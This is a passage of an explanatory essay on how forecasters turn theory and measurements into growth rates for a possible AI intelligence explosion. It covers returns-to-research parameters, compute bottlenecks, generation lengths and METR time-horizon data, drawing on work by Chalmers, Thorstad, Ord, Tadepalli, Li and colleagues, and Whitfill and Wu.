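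If the conjecture is true, a closed system that studies mathematics will never run out of patterns to learn. This is compatible with the bound on complexity, because a short program can have endless consequences. But the system may not be able to find the next pattern, just as the existence of Blum's ever faster programs doesn't give anyone a way to find them. The patterns might also have nothing to do with building better AI.

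The conjecture also doesn't limit how long each discovery takes. If a system found its first pattern in a day, and each later one took twice as much computation as the one before, the first ten would take nearly three years on the same computer and the next ten nearly 3,000 years.

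## How theory and measurement are turned into growth rates

Forecasters who want a rate of improvement usually choose a growth equation and estimate its numbers from the record of research. The simplest version is

dI/dt = cI^r,

where I is ability, c sets the pace, and r is the returns parameter. Doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. If c = 1 and ability starts at 1, three values of r give very different results:

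| r | Ability at time t | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 10 | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 22,026 | the same time |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | – | half as long as the last |

Growth is quadratic if r = 1/2 and exponential if r = 1. If r = 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and so on, so ability goes to infinity at t = 1, which mathematicians call a singularity. For any r above 1, the singularity comes at t = 1/(r − 1), which is 10 if r = 1.1 and 100 if r = 1.01.

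Hardly anyone expects ability to become infinite. Forecasters use the equation to describe growth until some limit ends it, but the equation doesn't show when that will happen. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve of the r = 2 kind to two thousand years of world population. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without this happening.

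### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers based his argument for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis. Roughly, if one designer is more intelligent than another by some percentage, the systems it can design are more intelligent by at least the same percentage. Suppose humans have an intelligence of 1 and build a system with 1.2. That system is 20 per cent more intelligent than its designers, so it can build one with 1.44. If each generation repeats the 20 per cent gain, intelligence grows about a thousandfold in 38 generations.

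If every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential, with r = 1. If a system with twice the intelligence also designs its successor in half the time, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and r = 2. The thesis covers only the gain per generation, so finding r requires a further assumption about how long each generation takes.

Yudkowsky compared "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. In a bomb, k might be about 2.3. But any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth if generations stay the same length, so r = 1 in both cases and only c differs. For r to exceed 1, k must rise or generations must get shorter as ability grows.

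The growth rate also depends heavily on the length of a generation. The reactor's neutrons doubled so slowly because a small share of them emerged late. If they had all emerged immediately, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, 1,200 times as fast.

Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this evidence comes down to a single case, Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater talent for design helped produce the computer. A high return at the start of a field doesn't show what the return will be after decades of research have used up the easier discoveries. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer, so the case is about skill in design and not intelligence in general. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself thought that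 rejecting the thesis was the most promising way to resist his argument.

### Estimating returns from research effort

Recent forecasts mostly replace intelligence with something easier to measure, such as the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. Call this efficiency A. An equation by the economist Charles Jones then gives its growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ scales the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If β is positive, improvements get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^r with r = 1 + λ − β. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.3. Because r is above 1, the equation produces a singularity even though improvements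 keep getting harder to find.

Many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but the two usually differ. In this example the ratio is 1.6. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the ratio the "returns to research" and warns that good estimates of it for frontier AI are hard to get.

Over a period of steady progress, the ratio r equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The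 evidence therefore doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. All these estimates come from research done mostly by people, so the Lucas critique applies to them.

Even a high ratio may not be enough, because Jones's equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and AI can do only some of them. An explosion then requires that the AI become efficient enough at the tasks it can do and that the share left to humans shrink fast enough. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the second condition, again with 1 as the threshold, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

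Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws from the plausible values. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges simply span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Uncertainty about returns creates even greater uncertainty about dates. Li and colleagues use an earlier estimate of λ/β, with a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09, and assume that AI efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. If the ratio is above 1, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years. The mean time is infinite, because a ratio only just above 1 can delay the singularity almost indefinitely. Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate their model and are not forecasts.

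### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that ability will grow at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten. One is that a claim this unusual needs much stronger support than a few suggestive considerations. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, and the estimates above don't meet the standard either. But it has less force against more modest forecasts, such as five years of progress in one year.

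Thorstad also argues that research gets harder as it uses up the easier ideas. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's Law only by spending far more on research.

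The chip figures suggest high returns to research effort. If progress was steady while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen 18-fold, or about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of capacity, so λ/β was about 5. If the chips had been able to do the research themselves, and new factories had been free, r would have been well above 1. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly.

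Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If a company can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Jones's equation leaves out this limit, whereas Tadepalli's model includes it for tasks that only humans can do. A bottleneck still allows a large gain before it takes effect, since the company in this example could do up to ten years of work in one.

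Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits make it very likely that growth will end, but they are little help in predicting when, especially for growth that comes from software.

The last objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a steady rise in ratings.

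The philosopher Toby Ord replies that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Better algorithms also raise ratings. According to Yudkowsky, the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

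Ord's point also makes r harder to interpret. If ability grows exponentially, r = 1, but the logarithm of ability then grows at a constant rate, so on that scale r = 0. A change of scale can't create or remove a singularity as long as both scales are unlimited, because the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity at the same moment as the quantity. Changing to a scale with a maximum can remove one, because when a system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity, its accuracy merely reaches 100 per cent.

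### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

The growth equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a model can't help to build its successor until its training is finished. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, Ord shows how much difference this delay makes.

Suppose each generation adds A² to ability A, which is the step-by-step version of r = 2. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after six generations it is about 10.7 trillion. If each generation takes two months, this takes a year. Ability is still finite, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

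Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires two things:

- The generations must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- Ability must eventually pass every level.

However large the gains, ability can't reach infinity in finite time (a singularity) unless generation times shrink fast enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n units of time, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies ability A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 instead, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 units of time, and ability goes to infinity within that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n. The second case resembles Hutter's speed explosion in that the singularity comes almost entirely from shrinking generation times.

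Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of Jones's equation in which improvements help research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents a singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and λ/β = 1.386, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

Growth like this lies between exponential growth and a singularity. One continuous example is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from 2, ability reaches about 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3, and 27 million billion at time 4, but it never becomes infinite. The equation dA/dt = cA^r can't produce this kind of growth for any r. But if generations have a minimum length, it occurs whenever the gain per generation rises faster than ability.

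Ord thinks a minimum length is very likely. Designing a new way to print chips takes decades, improving how a model is trained takes months, and rewriting the code around a model takes an agent seconds. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out unless the slower parts also improved.

Suppose each generation adds 20 per cent to ability, and generations shorten from a year to a month and then stop shortening. Growth speeds up during the change and then becomes exponential again, with ability multiplying by about 9 each year instead of 1.2. Ord expects growth to level off later as ability approaches some ceiling. Even if the curve kept its shape, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

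It is very hard to tell from a short record which kind of growth is under way. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, someone using the simple equation might conclude that r was above 1 and expect a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, ability would grow forever without reaching a singularity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole growth curve, including the part that has not yet been measured.

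Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives and already knows how strong the acceleration would be. If each improvement doubles ability and r is about 1.39, the observer needs roughly eight improvements to keep the risk of error at 5 per cent. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time to the singularity remains. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the observer needs about 130, but about 60 per cent of the time remains. Real observers would take longer because they know much less.

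### Whether compute limits research

AI researchers also need computers to run their experiments. If AI systems provided a million extra researchers but no extra computers, progress would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows a standard formula for total research effort, with compute fixed at 1 and equal weight on compute and labour:

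| Labour | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort if σ = 1/2 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Research effort if σ = 2 | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |

Without more compute, extra labour soon adds almost nothing to research effort if σ is below 1, but can keep raising it if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for r. If σ is above 1, r is still 1 + λ − β in the long run. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and equal weights, r falls from 1.3 to 0.9, so there is no explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means improvements get easier to find. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

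Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per employee, so they compared compute per employee with relative prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means a doubling of relative wages was associated with about six times as much compute per employee.

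Their other version accounts for the greater compute needed to experiment on larger models. It measures research in experiments near the size of the best current model, and it gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that adding labour is almost useless without more experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that fraction from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version also uses training compute to explain compute per employee, so the same figures appear on both sides of the equation.

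Even the first version's estimate isn't reliably above 1. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe these results as similar to their main ones, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies the opposite conclusion about whether compute prevents an explosion.

Much also depends on how well researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. If AI systems keep getting better at designing small experiments, a shortage of compute will matter less than their second version suggests.

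### What measurements of AI progress add

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli uses METR's figures for software and research tasks. The longest time horizon on these tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. From 2023 it doubled every 131 days, or grew about sevenfold a year. When Ord wrote in August 2026, the longest tasks in METR's test took people 16 hours, and the test couldn't measure longer horizons.

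We can't infer r from a rising time horizon alone, because companies were adding staff and compute throughout. Tadepalli therefore combines the faster trend with estimates of how much of the growth came from software (46 per cent) and how long research tasks take. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed humans, which gives the returns of 3.45. The slower trend would reduce them to about 2.3. Efficiency is the tighter limit in both cases, so the choice of trend hardly changes the overall result. Ord also warns that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind METR uses, and that it could still be poor at creative work.

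Falling prices are more direct evidence of efficiency. Tadepalli's main source uses the prices of models that anyone can download to estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. Excluding the effect of better hardware, the estimate is about 3.2-fold a year. On its own, this would raise Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to about 1.4.

That estimate comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of how much more efficient training has become. This lowers the figure to 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate used to calculate the ratio of 1.07. But the plausible range runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which would give ratios from about 0.5 to 2.3. Forecasters would learn more from a better measurement of this rate than from better figures for everything else in Tadepalli's model.

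AI companies also publish figures on how much their own research relies on AI. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. Li and colleagues point out that the figure measures activity and isn't an estimate of λ/β. OpenAI had also added compute, and people were still steering the work.

A list of research tasks would be more useful because it could show directly what share of the work still needs people. Tadepalli describes a study in which Favaro and Wright sorted Anthropic's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Favaro and Wright published only the totals, so Tadepalli estimated the share from time horizons.

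Figures on automation are evidence about how soon an equation that assumes AI does all the research will apply, but they don't determine r. Until that equation applies, the tasks that still need people could be the bottleneck, as in Tadepalli's model.

### Whether any theorem fixes r

Learning theory comes closest to providing a value for r. Under the general PAC bounds, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples. If we define ability as 1 divided by the margin, ability after m examples is √m, leaving out constants. If examples arrive at a steady rate, ability grows as √t, which satisfies the growth equation with r = −1.

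A more able system might collect data faster, say at a rate proportional to I^s. The same calculation then gives r = s − 1, so an explosion requires the rate of data collection to grow faster than the square of ability. If some rule in the class is always right, halving the error takes only about twice as many examples, and r = s.

The missing step is finding a value for s. PAC bounds show how many examples are enough, but not how much faster a better predictor can get useful ones. They also cover the worst case, whereas real systems often learn from far fewer examples. Someone would also have to show how accuracy on one kind of question translates into skill at AI research.

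The other two theories are even less help in estimating growth rates. An agent that rewrites itself stays within the same class of computable tasks whether r is 1/2 or 2. Legg's theorem relates a predictor's power to its complexity, but no known formula converts bits of complexity into research speed.

The theory of optimal agents implies that the growth equation can't hold forever on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence, because the scale stops at 1 and every solution with a positive c eventually passes every level, whatever r is. But the equation could hold with any r until ability got close to the maximum. To derive a limit on r, a forecaster would need to know how far today's systems are from the maximum and how a gain in score affects research, and nobody can calculate either.

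### Whether any theorem fixes the time per generation

Ord's theorem shows what follows if generations have a minimum length, but not that they do. Computability theory doesn't set a minimum, because it allows any finite amount of time. Complexity theory does contain proven minimums. For example, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by ordinary arithmetic takes at least 500 million multiplications, but a computer that performs a billion billion multiplications a second could do that in half a nanosecond.

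Getting a useful minimum time from this would require a proof that training a better successor takes a very large number of such operations, many of which must happen one after another. A new design might need far fewer. A bound on the number of examples doesn't by itself give a useful minimum time either, because a company can often collect many examples at once. The two-month training run in the earlier example was an engineering assumption, as is any minimum that forecasters use today.

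### Whether any theorem fixes the substitution of labour for compute

Researchers can replace compute with thought by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. This can't always work, because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program. But researchers need to predict only training runs, and they already extrapolate from small models to large ones. A theorem would limit σ only if it showed that useful training runs are hard to predict. Diagonal arguments don't show this, because they use programs built to defeat a particular predictor.

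The need for outside information sets a firmer limit. No amount of thought can replace the second medical test in the Bayes' rule example, so extra thinking about a fixed set of observations has a maximum value. This resembles the case where σ is below 1, except that data is scarce instead of compute. But many AI experiments take place entirely inside a computer, and a program could in principle work out their results. To apply the limit to σ, a forecaster would need to know how much of AI research depends on facts about the outside world.

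Whitfill and Wu also assume that σ stays the same however much labour a company has. With this assumption, they can estimate σ from a few years of data, but no theorem in computability, learning theory or the theory of optimal agents implies that σ is constant. The estimates come from companies with at most a few thousand employees, and forecasters apply them to companies with millions of AI researchers.
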